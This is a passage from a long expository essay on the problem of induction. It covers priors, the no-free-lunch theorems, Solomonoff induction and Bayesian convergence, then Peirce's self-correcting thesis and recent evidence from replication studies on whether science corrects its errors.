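After seeing two 1s, Ben assigns a probability of 3/4 to the third digit being 1. His prior gives 1/4 each to 000 and 111 and 1/12 to each of the other six strings, so he considered 111 three times as probable as 110 before he saw any data.

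Ada and Ben saw the same digits and followed the same rule, but Ada started out neutral between strings and Ben between frequencies. Both could claim to have started without favourites, but nobody can be neutral in both ways at once. Ada had in effect assumed from the start that earlier digits are no guide to later ones. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) writes that the established view among Bayesians is that a prior expresses someone's inductive assumptions, which nobody can justify absolutely.

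### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the 1990s David Wolpert and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer extended Ada's result to every possible method of learning. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example in which you predict each morning, for three days, whether your oatmeal will be tasty, from the previous days alone. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method is right on all three days in exactly one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three, and on none in one. Across the eight histories, expecting each bowl to be like the last one is therefore right exactly as often as expecting the opposite.

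The best-known theorem concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. Suppose that each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and that you have tasted six of them. The other two could turn out in four ways. Whatever you predict about them, you will be entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. In general, every learning algorithm has an average error of exactly 1/2 under these conditions:

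- There are two possible labels, such as "tasty" and "not tasty", and the possible instances are finite in number or can at least be listed.
- The score counts only instances that were not among the training examples.
- A wrong label costs one point and a right one costs nothing.
- The average gives equal weight to every way in which the labels could depend on the instances.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, holding back some of the data and seeing which method predicts it best. On Wolpert's view, they have no more formal justification for this than for choosing the method that predicts it worst.

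The theorem depends mostly on the last condition. If every labelling has equal weight, you can infer nothing about the seventh bowl from the six you have tasted, just as Ada could infer nothing about the third digit from two 1s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote critics who called this equal weighting the definition of a random universe "in which learning is impossible". The theorem therefore doesn't show that all methods do equally well in our world, and Wolpert never said that it did.

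A weaker result does not rely on an average. For every algorithm that uses only the data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves several results of this kind about predicting an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Say a method succeeds if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on. If it is right from the hundredth digit on, the first 99 digits and the method together determine the rest of the sequence. There are finitely many possibilities for those 99 digits, and the same holds for any other starting point, so all the sequences on which the method succeeds could be put in a list. No list, even an infinite one, can contain every infinite sequence, so the method fails on incomparably more sequences than it succeeds on. It also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite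 prediction and succeeds only where the original fails.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare these theorems to the half of Hume's argument that deals with reason alone. A sceptic would still need the other half, which deals with experience.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard algorithms use both data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user thinks worth considering. Mathematicians can often prove that such an algorithm does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the user's model.

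Suppose that a hospital wants to predict from blood tests which patients will develop an infection, and its statisticians write down 1,000 possible rules. The simplest algorithm picks whichever rule made the fewest mistakes on past patients. With F rules and n patients, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule by at most

√(ln F / 2n)

For 1,000 rules and 10,000 patients, this is about 0.019. If the best rule is wrong about 10 per cent of patients, the algorithm will on average choose one that is wrong about at most 12 per cent. Picking the rule with the most mistakes would get about as close to the worst rule. Relative to the same model, the usual algorithm therefore has a justification that its opposite lacks. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because under the theorem's equal weighting we should expect the best and worst of the 1,000 rules both to be wrong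 about half the time.

The guarantee assumes that past and future patients are independent samples from the same population. This is a limited form of the uniformity principle, and a new strain of bacteria could make it false. The guarantee also does not show that any of the 1,000 rules is good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the choice of rules leads back to Hume's problem, as Norton's local facts do. Still, the user of such an algorithm has to state her assumptions, so others can criticise them.

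A learner's assumptions are harder to identify in deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers. These networks can represent almost any function, so choosing a network rules out very few functions. Yet the usual training procedure tends to find fairly simple solutions among the many that fit the data. Some of the inductive bias therefore comes from the training procedure, and the user never writes it down as a model.

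### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to suit every subject. It covers every pattern that a computer could produce, and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. The prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum includes every program p, written in 0s and 1s, that makes a chosen computer print something beginning with x. It leaves out programs that only add digits to a shorter program that already does this. Roughly, M(x) is the chance that the computer's output would begin with x if you wrote its program by tossing a coin.

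Each extra digit in a program halves its weight. Suppose the shortest program for printing 0s for ever has 20 digits, and the shortest for printing ten 0s followed by 1s has 35. The program for endless 0s then has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight. After ten 0s, both programs fit the data, but the learner strongly expects another 0. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this weighting as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Occam's preference for simple ones. They think Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising the best possible induction.

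If a computable process generates the digits, the predictions of Solomonoff's learner approach the true probabilities with probability 1. The process can be random, as long as a computer could calculate its probabilities. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes the convergence as rapid.

There is also a limit on how badly the learner can do on any sequence at all. Suppose that each prediction costs −log₂ q points, where q is the probability it gave to the digit that came up. Saying 1/2 costs one point, and saying 1/4 costs two. If the prior gives some rival predictor a weight of w, the learner can never lose more than

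−log₂ w

points more than that rival. The reason is that the learner gives every string at least w times the probability that the rival gives it. A rival with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore never get more than ten points ahead, even after a million digits. Schurz's optimality theorem for meta-induction comes from the same branch of mathematics.

The guarantee of true predictions depends on the assumption that nature is computable, which nobody has shown. The prior also depends on the choice of computer. In some programming languages, "ten 0s, then 1s" might be a single basic instruction and "0s for ever" a long program, so someone using a computer with such a language would expect a 1 after ten 0s. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls a computer like this "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue".

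The usual reply is that any universal computer can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so two versions of the prior never differ by more than a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists have treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant for this reason. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine. But a translating program of 100 binary digits allows a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, and Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as you like. A jeweller with only 500 emeralds therefore cannot rely on the method's long-run success.

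According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff considered subjectivity in a learner desirable and necessary, and he rejected an objective machine he had found because it contained no prior information.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the learner's success. The guarantee holds because the prior gives every computable process some weight. Any other prior that does this would have the same kind of guarantee, whether or not it favoured simple patterns.

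### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Doing so would require working out which programs will eventually print a given string, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that rules out any other computable learner with the same powers.

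For any learner that a computer can run, there is an endless sequence of 0s and 1s in which the learner never gives a probability above 1/2 to the digit that actually comes next. At each step, the learner uses the digits so far to calculate the probability that the next one will be 1. If that probability is 1/2 or more, the next digit is 0. Otherwise, it is 1. Yet a computer could produce the whole sequence by running the learner and applying this rule.

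Laplace's rule is easy to defeat. It starts by giving the next digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, so we write 0. It then gives 1/3, so we write 1, then 1/2, so we write 0, then 2/5, so we write 1. The pattern in the resulting sequence, 010101…, is obvious, but Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin toss would. We could build a learner that also checks for alternating digits, but the same trick would defeat it with a different sequence. Putnam, as quoted by Belot, concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

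The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, used probabilities that a computer can approach from below, with estimates that never go down. Solomonoff's prior is of this kind. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can go down. Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approach the predictions from below. If it could, we could write 1s until its estimate for another 1 rose above 1/2, write a 0, and start again. The learner would keep predicting another 1 just before a 0 arrived, so it would never learn this computable sequence.

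A programmer could approximate Solomonoff's prior by running each program for a limited time. Neth argues that relying on such approximations undermines the reply about the choice of machine. Different versions of the prior eventually agree, but nobody can use them. The approximations people can use may never agree, because each fails on some computable sequence, and different approximations can fail on different sequences.

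### Whether the theorems undercut meta-induction

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, argues that his theorems apply to Schurz's method too. Someone who follows the methods with the best records predicts the next digit no better than anyone else, on average over all sequences. Schurz had objected that this average assumes all sequences have equal weight. Wolpert replies that we can average over all possible priors instead. Loosely speaking, one algorithm then beats another under as many priors as it loses under.

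Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this makes the same assumption at a higher level. The three-digit example shows he is right. If we average evenly over every way of dividing probability among the eight strings, each string gets 1/8 by symmetry, which is Ada's prior again.

The two theorems are nevertheless compatible, because methods with the same average loss can differ in how far they fall behind the best method in the worst case. Suppose that one forecaster always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and a cautious one always predicts 0.5, and that each loses the distance between the prediction and the digit. Over the eight strings, all three lose an average of 0.5 per digit. But if the string is 000, the forecaster who always predicts 1 loses a full point per digit more than the one who always predicts 0. The cautious forecaster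 is never more than half a point per digit behind the better of the other two. Schurz's guarantee concerns only how far the meta-inductivist can fall behind the best method.

Wolpert accepts that there are "free lunches" of this kind, but denies that they give a reason to prefer one method to another under standard Bayesian decision theory. He also thinks they matter little to working scientists, who compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them. Schurz replies that Ada's kind of prior gives a total probability of zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction does better in the long run than the methods it dominates. There are uncountably many of these sequences, and he sees no reason to exclude them in advance.

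Wolpert also describes a prior under which choosing the method with the worst record does better than chance, while choosing the one with the best record does worse. Schurz answers that his theorem covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. If she can see what the method of choosing the worst performer predicts, she will start to follow it once it succeeds.

Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Wolpert thought Schurz favoured Ben's equal weighting of frequencies, and objected that statistical physics successfully gives equal weight to patterns instead. Schurz denies favouring either, and adds that the physicists' weights describe physical systems, not what anyone should believe before making observations.

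Schurz has the stronger argument about his own theorem, which holds for every sequence and so doesn't depend on any average. But someone with Ada's prior expects every method to do equally well, and the theorem gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Hypotheses with no chance

Dogma also has a counterpart in Bayes's rule, which is easiest to see using odds. To update the odds on a hypothesis, we multiply them by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

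Suppose a geologist in the 1920s gives Bretz's giant flood a probability of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. She then makes three independent observations, each ten times more probable if the flood happened than if it didn't. Her odds become 10 to 999, then 100 to 999, then 1,000 to 999, so the probability rises to about 1 per cent, then 9 per cent, then 50 per cent. A colleague who started at one in a billion would need nine such observations to reach about 50 per cent, but evidence could still persuade him. A colleague who started at exactly 0 would still be at 0 after a million observations, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

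People can give a hypothesis a prior of zero without meaning to. Suppose that Ben has seen a thousand 1s and no 0s. He gives the next 1 a probability of 1,001/1,002, but the probability that the next m digits will all be 1s is

1,001 / (1,001 + m)

The probability that the next m digits are all 1s is about a half when m is a thousand, and it approaches zero as m grows. So however many 1s Ben sees, he will give zero probability to the law that the machine always prints 1. Keynes required a generalisation to have a non-zero prior, and Ben's prior, though it seems fair, doesn't meet this condition. Solomonoff's prior does, because it gives some weight to the program that prints 1s for ever.

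Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can avoid such zeros. On the sequence we construct to defeat it, the learner gives each new digit a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the whole infinite sequence is zero. But a prior of zero is not a dogma if its holder is willing to replace it. In 1890 physicists gave general relativity no probability because nobody had thought of it, and they gave it one when Einstein proposed it. Bayes's rule doesn't describe how to replace a prior in this way, so a program that only updated by the rule could not do it.

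### When learners must come to agree

People who start with different priors often end up agreeing. Suppose a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time. Carol gives the higher figure a probability of 0.1, and Dan gives it 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds on the higher figure by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 18 heads and 8 tails, Carol's probability is about 0.998, and Dan's is even closer to 1.

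In 1962 the American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result, which Neth explains. If Dan gives a probability above zero to every claim that Carol does, including claims about the whole infinite future, then Carol must be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they see more of the same data. If Carol also gives a probability above zero to every claim that Dan does, Dan must be certain of this too.

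If the condition fails, they may never agree. Suppose Dan is sure that a machine prints each digit by tossing a fair coin, while Carol gives some probability to it printing only 0s. If it does print only 0s, Carol will become almost certain that 0s will follow forever, but Dan will still give this no probability. In 2018 Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that when the condition fails in this way, the person in Carol's position must give some probability to their disagreement growing towards the maximum.

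Even where the theorem applies, we can't use it to work out how long agreement will take. Suppose an optimist starts with a probability of 0.01 that the fine-structure constant, α, will never change. She spreads the other 0.99 over the days on which α might first change, with half of it on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on. If α is still the same after ten days, her probability that it will never change has risen to about 91 per cent. A pessimist also starts with 0.01, but puts nearly all of his 0.99 on the eleventh day. After ten days without a change, he is about 99 per cent sure that α will change the next day.

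If tomorrow passes without a change, the pessimist will have to give up his prediction. He cannot postpone the predicted change indefinitely, because his probabilities add up to 1 and he has assigned nearly all of that total to one day. The evidence will therefore bring his predictions close to the optimist's by the day after tomorrow, but he has no reason under Bayes's rule to change his mind tonight.

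## Whether science corrects its own errors

The American philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) thought that scientists make mistakes but will find and correct them if they apply their methods for long enough. This is the self-correcting thesis. If it is true, scientists can admit that they start from assumptions they cannot prove and still expect to get closer to the truth. Philosophers dispute whether Peirce gave a good reason to believe it. Since about 2010, researchers have also collected a lot of evidence about how often published results fail when somebody repeats the work, and what happens to those results afterwards.

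### Peirce's thesis and Laudan's objection

Peirce, who worked as a scientist for nearly thirty years, meant the error-correcting thesis to justify induction. In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, the American philosopher Deborah Mayo (2005) quotes his claim that a conclusion may be wrong at any stage, but "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

Peirce divided scientific method into three steps. If people on one street fall ill, a doctor might guess that their well is contaminated (abduction), work out that people who use another well should be healthy (deduction), and check whether they are (induction). *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (Bakalis, 2010) reports that Peirce's early papers claimed the power of self-correction only for induction. By 1898 he claimed it for "inquiry of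 every type", and from 1903 he held that the three steps correct errors when used together.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, placed Peirce in a tradition of writers on method who had believed something similar. Laudan divided the thesis into two claims:

- In the long run, scientists will refute any theory that is false.
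- Once they have refuted a theory, they have a method for finding another that is closer to the truth.

A weaker version of the second claim requires only that scientists can tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth. Laudan complained that Peirce stated the thesis for science in general but defended it only for estimating frequencies, where it is nearly trivial.

To see why it is nearly trivial, suppose that 30 per cent of the balls in a large bag are red, and that you estimate this figure by drawing balls at random. The typical error after n draws is

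√(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

which is about 0.046 after 100 draws and 0.0046 after 10,000. Your estimate improves because of the mathematics of random draws, and Reichenbach's convergence argument gives a similar result for any frequency that has a limit. But nothing comparable applies to theories. An astronomer who went on measuring Mercury's orbit would have found the discrepancy with Newton's theory ever more precisely, but the measurements would never have turned into Einstein's theory.

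Even when estimating frequencies, persisting with the same method corrects only errors due to chance. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* posted about ten million mock ballots for the presidential election. More than two million people replied, and the magazine predicted a comfortable win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its names from telephone directories and lists of car owners, and Landon's supporters seem to have been keener to reply. Sending another ten million ballots to the same sort of people would have produced the same mistake. Peirce understood the importance of random selection, and Mayo notes that the historian Stephen Stigler credits Peirce with explaining and using randomisation in experiments.

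Bakalis defends Peirce with a case from chemistry. Most eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. By Bakalis's count, the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier went through four hypotheses before other chemists accepted his theory that burning uses up oxygen. Lavoisier also believed that all acids contain oxygen, so he gave it a name meaning "acid-former". In 1810 the English chemist Humphry Davy correctly argued that hydrochloric acid contains none. Chemists had removed one large error and then a smaller one that came with the correction, much as Peirce would have expected. But even a hundred such successes wouldn't show that the method must succeed, which is what Laudan wanted a reason to believe.

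### What a severe test can expose

Mayo answers that Laudan and other critics misunderstood the thesis. On her reading, Peirce did not think that theories improve automatically as the data pile up. He thought that scientists can design tests that would probably expose a particular error if they had made it. A hypothesis H passes a severe test, in Mayo's sense, under two conditions:

- The results agree with H.
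- If H were false, the test would very probably have given results that agreed with H less well.

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 5 per cent of patients get a rash from its new drug. It gives the drug to 20 patients, and none of them gets a rash. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the chance of this would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the trial could easily have missed the problem. If the company had tried the drug on 100 patients without a single rash, the corresponding chance would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The larger trial would almost certainly have exposed the error, so its result is good evidence for the claim.

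These probabilities describe the test, not the hypothesis. Peirce thought it made no sense to ask how probable a hypothesis is, since it is either true or false in the only universe we have. He said such a probability would mean something only "if universes were as plentiful as blackberries". Mayo therefore needs no priors, which is an advantage because priors are hard to justify. She also goes further than Popper, who treated a passed test as a report on the past. For Mayo, if the test would probably have found a certain error and did not, we have evidence that the error is absent. If we were merely lucky, further tests should show it. If chance produces a result once in 20 tries, it will produce that result in all of the next three independent tries only once in 8,000 times.

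This answers part of Laudan's objection, because severe tests can find errors in theories as well as in estimates. Psychologists in Peirce's time believed that people cannot tell two weights apart if the difference is below a certain threshold. Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow found that people who had to guess did better than chance however small the difference was. But refuting the threshold theory did not show what should replace it. Passing a severe test can also support only part of a theory. The eclipse photographs of 1919 severely tested general relativity's claim that starlight bends by a certain amount near the sun, but they did not test the whole theory as severely. An unknown theory might predict the same bending and differ from Einstein's elsewhere.

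Peirce had a low opinion of what he called the "pooh-pooh argument", a kind of induction in which people keep a belief because nothing has contradicted it so far, though nobody has looked in a way that would probably have found a contradiction. He thought people could not avoid it in ordinary life, but he did not count it as scientific. Mayo remarks that an error in a crude induction may correct itself, "but with a bang". The belief that the fine-structure constant will not change at midnight seems to rest on this kind of argument, since no measurement before then can test it severely.

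Other errors go undetected because all the available tests rely on the same mistaken assumption. In 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, based on how oil drops moved through air between electrified plates. His value was about 0.6 per cent too low, mainly because the figure he used for the viscosity of air was about 0.4 per cent too low. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure would have repeated the error. Around 1930, other physicists calculated the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which don't depend on the viscosity of air, and got a higher value. They then measured the viscosity again and found the mistake.

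Repeating a study can therefore correct errors caused by chance, and a new method can correct a false assumption that the old ones shared. But every method scientists have depends on the assumption that past results are some guide to future ones. Mayo's argument also applies only when somebody carries out a severe test, and many published claims are never tested that way.

### How errors can survive

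John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, is the best-known critic of the idea that science corrects itself automatically. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), he argues that the share of scientific results that are true can fall as well as rise. Nineteenth-century phrenologists produced many false findings, and tobacco companies in the twentieth century paid for research that made the dangers of smoking look uncertain.

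The history of scurvy shows that people can lose a correction after making it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six remedies on twelve sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in the 1790s, and scurvy almost vanished in the fleet. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, but few people noticed because steamships had made voyages shorter. When scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 that carried lime juice, some doctors began to doubt that citrus fruit prevented it, and many later blamed tainted meat. In 1907 two Norwegian scientists, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, produced a similar disease in guinea pigs, which allowed researchers to test one food after another.

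Defenders of science often cite aeroplanes and computers as proof that it makes progress. Ioannidis considers this a weak argument, because the number of true results can grow while the number of false ones grows faster. His objection is fair if the claim is that most published papers are right, but less persuasive if the claim is only that errors get corrected where people depend on the results. An engineer, for example, soon finds out if a wing does not produce lift.

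Ioannidis also made a rough estimate of what happens to new findings in psychology:

| | Replication reaches the right answer | Replication reaches the wrong answer | Nobody attempts a replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is true | at most 1% | well under 1% | 43% |
| The finding is false | at most 1% | 2% | 53% |

Science corrects itself only in the cell for false findings that a replication exposes. The last column is so large because psychologists rarely repeated one another's work. A search of the 100 most cited psychology journals since 1900 found that only about 1 per cent of papers reported replications, and fewer than a fifth of those repeated the original method directly.

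The 53 per cent comes from a simple calculation. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose that psychologists test 1,000 hypotheses, that 100 of them are true, and that an average study has a 35 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. They will then get 35 significant results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so the share of significant results that are false is

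45 / (35 + 45) ≈ 56 per cent

Ioannidis subtracted the few false findings that somebody had tried to replicate. But nobody knows how many of the hypotheses psychologists test are true. If half are, only 12.5 per cent of the significant results would be false by the same calculation. Ioannidis thought that unchallenged errors might make up anywhere from 30 to 95 per cent of the findings in a given area. Getting a better estimate required repeating the studies.

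### Repeating published studies

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the first large replication attempt, which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97 had found statistically significant effects, but only 36 per cent of their replications did. The New York Times (2026) gives the rate as 39 per cent, the share that the replicating teams judged to have matched the original result. It adds that in a later project on cancer biology, fewer than half of 50 experiments replicated successfully.

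The largest project so far is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports SCORE's main replication results, which cover 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. By this criterion, 49 per cent of the papers and 55 per cent of the claims replicated.

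The replication rate depends a good deal on the criterion. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 criteria, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The strictest required the original estimate to lie within the new study's margin of error. The most generous pooled the old data with the new, so the original result counted as evidence in its own favour.

The effects were also much smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so a typical factor explained roughly 6 per cent of the differences between people in the original study and 1 per cent in the replication. Some decline was predictable, because the team chose only positive results, which are more likely than others to have benefited from luck. Small samples in the new studies do not explain the failures well. At least half of the replications had at least a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large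 as the original one, though they could still have missed a much smaller real effect.

Other SCORE teams reanalysed existing data instead of collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they could get data for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. When they repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got exactly the published result for 54 per cent and at least roughly the same result for 74 per cent. For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts independently chose how to analyse the same data. About three quarters of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only a third gave nearly the same figure.

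The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which first released its results in 2025, examined laboratory biology. Its organisers picked 60 experiments at random from those that laboratories could repeat at modest cost, all from papers with mainly Brazilian authors. The experiments used three common methods, including a maze that measures anxiety in rats and mice. The organisers assigned each experiment to three laboratories and did not tell them which paper it came from. After excluding replications that departed too far from the plan or had other faults, they had usable results for 45 experiments. Only 20 per cent of these gave a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Replication rates by four other criteria were as high as 44 per cent.

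Many of the Brazilian replications were less sensitive than planned because measurements varied more than in the original papers. Among experiments with adequate sensitivity, replication rates were between 26 and 38 per cent. After releasing the first version, the organisers also found mistakes in their own work and revised the data for 26 of the 143 completed replications. So a failed replication, though evidence against a finding, can itself be wrong. Tyner and colleagues point out that a successful one can also mislead if both studies use the same faulty measure.

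### What happens to a discredited finding

For science to correct itself, scientists have to find errors and then stop relying on them. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, an article for the Good Science Project, the American social scientist Paul von Hippel looks at the psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated. Seven years later, researchers were citing the findings that had failed to replicate just as often as those that had replicated, and they rarely mentioned the failures. He adds that other studies have found the same pattern in psychology and economics.

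The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports a slightly more hopeful result from a study that Ioannidis led. After other researchers contradicted a psychology paper, favourable citations fell slightly and critical ones rose slightly. Only half of the papers that mentioned the dispute gave any argument or evidence for the original finding. Citations are an imperfect measure, because psychologists may keep citing a famous experiment after they stop believing in it. But a student who reads the citing papers would seldom learn that the finding had been contradicted.

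Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a stronger effect. In 2012 the economists Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray found that citations of biomedical papers fell sharply after a retraction and stayed low. But researchers who still cite retracted papers can be careless. In 2020 the information scientist Jodi Schneider and her colleagues studied citations of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted in 2008 because its author had falsified data. Of the 112 later citations they examined, 107 did not mention the retraction.

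A powerful defender can also delay a correction. The London psychologist Hans Eysenck published results in which a kind of talking therapy seemed to give people a 100 per cent chance of avoiding cancer. UnHerd's *Why there should never be heroes in science* (2020) recounts that critics, including a statistician who had seen the raw data, attacked these results in the early 1990s. Eysenck replied that the criticisms were full of errors but had at least drawn attention to his work. He died in 1997, and King's College London did not investigate the papers until more than twenty years later.

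The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leaders had not died. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published less in the speciality, while people who had never worked with the scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

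This suggests that eminent scientists, or their allies, keep some outsiders away, perhaps without meaning to. It doesn't show that the eminent scientists were wrong, since outsiders may bring new questions rather than corrections. It also doesn't show that a field improves only after a leader dies. But if newcomers wait for a leader's death before they enter a field, Peirce's long run may be longer than necessary.

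### Rewards and the filter of publication

Peirce's argument about frequencies works only if researchers see a fair sample of the results, and journals may not publish one. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories test a teaching method that has no effect on examination marks, and that each laboratory's estimate has a typical error of 2 points. Suppose also that journals print only the results that are statistically significant and favourable. They will print about 25 estimates, all above 3.9 points, with an average of about 4.7 points. If another million laboratories do the same, readers will know this average more precisely, but it will still be about 4.7 points even though the true effect is zero.

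The philosopher Felipe Romero (2016), in *The Social Epistemology of Scientific Self-Correction*, concludes that nobody can assess the self-correcting thesis by looking at methods alone. The same experiment and statistics may remove errors in one scientific community and preserve them in another, depending on what the community publishes and rewards. Romero focuses on the priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever reports it first. A scientist who spends a year checking somebody else's discovery gets little credit if it holds up, and may antagonize the discoverer if it doesn't. When nobody checks a finding, other scientists build on it without knowing whether it is true.

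Ioannidis (2024) makes the same point about carelessness and fraud. If careful work is rewarded no more than careless work, and nobody is penalized, people who cut corners will outcompete those who do not. He adds that science has grown too large for the traditional ways of correcting the literature.

Rewards also affect whether people admit their own mistakes. Psychologists from several subfields have published 13 statements explaining why they no longer trust one of their own findings. The project's organisers also surveyed other scientists, whose answers suggested that researchers often lose confidence in their findings but rarely say so in print, so much of what scientists know about errors in their field may never reach their readers.

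Romero proposes a division of labour in which particular people have reason to do replication as part of the work of science. He in effect accepts much of Laudan's criticism, because he gives up the idea that the method corrects errors by its own nature. He also describes the conditions under which Peirce's claim would be true, which Peirce had not done.

### Whether the untestable assumptions are to blame

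The usual explanations for these failures do not include any untestable assumptions that science may rest on. Tyner and colleagues mention small samples, unreliable measurements, unreported negative results, a culture that rewards novelty, and practices such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. Researchers can study all of these with ordinary scientific methods.

Differences between fields and between ways of publishing also suggest that errors come more from research practices than from false axioms. Particle physicists assume that nature is uniform, just as psychologists do, but they usually claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce such a signal about once in 3.5 million tries. Some psychology journals now accept "registered reports", which they agree to publish before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that 44 per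 cent of these reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Selective reporting may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. But a false axiom would not explain any of it, since both kinds of paper rest on the same axioms.

A narrower kind of uniformity, across times and places, does matter. Anyone repeating a 2009 American study that showed people pictures of President Obama has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president. If the result differs, the original researchers can say that times have changed, which is another case of Duhem's point about auxiliary assumptions. But psychologists can test this explanation. In 2018 a project called Many Labs 2 repeated 28 findings with 125 groups of people in 36 countries and territories. About half of the findings replicated overall,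 and those that failed mostly failed everywhere. The Brazilian results are less clear. The original experiments differed from the replications more than the replications differed from one another, which suggests that something was wrong with the originals, but the replications also disagreed a good deal among themselves.

Nobody yet knows how much of the failure each ordinary cause explains. In SCORE, measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related to one another, and Tyner and colleagues did not investigate why particular studies failed. Still, the evidence is no reason to blame induction or the uniformity of nature. The replicators relied on both, because if an experiment that worked in 2012 had no bearing on what should happen in 2022, a different result in 2022 would not be evidence of a mistake.

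### Whether finding the failures is self-correction

Many scientists answer that these projects are an example of science correcting itself. Psychologists and biologists found the problem, measured it with scientific methods and published the results. Von Hippel notes that the 2015 findings led to reforms. More psychology journals now require researchers to state their hypotheses in advance, use large enough samples and publish their data. The researchers in SCORE could also predict fairly well which claims would replicate. Two groups were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time, whereas three automated systems had no consistent success.

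This is a good answer to anyone who says that scientists ignore evidence against their own work. But if finding errors counts as self-correction, and finding none counts as a sign that there are few to find, then nothing could be evidence against the thesis. Peirce's own version has this weakness because he set no time limit, so however long an error lasts, one can say that scientists have not persisted for long enough.

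The claim becomes testable if its defenders say how soon scientists should correct an error and what should change when they do. Three kinds of evidence would then count against it:

- Papers that researchers published after the reforms replicate no more often than earlier ones, by the same criterion.
- Ten or twenty years after a clear refutation, researchers still cite the finding as if nothing had happened.
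- Large replication projects stop when a particular sponsor stops paying, because universities and journals do not support them.

Some evidence of the second kind already exists, at least over seven years. On the third, SCORE involved 865 researchers and depended on funding from a military agency, but it attempted new replications for only 164 of the 3,900 papers in its sample. It is uncertain whether universities would pay for such work themselves.

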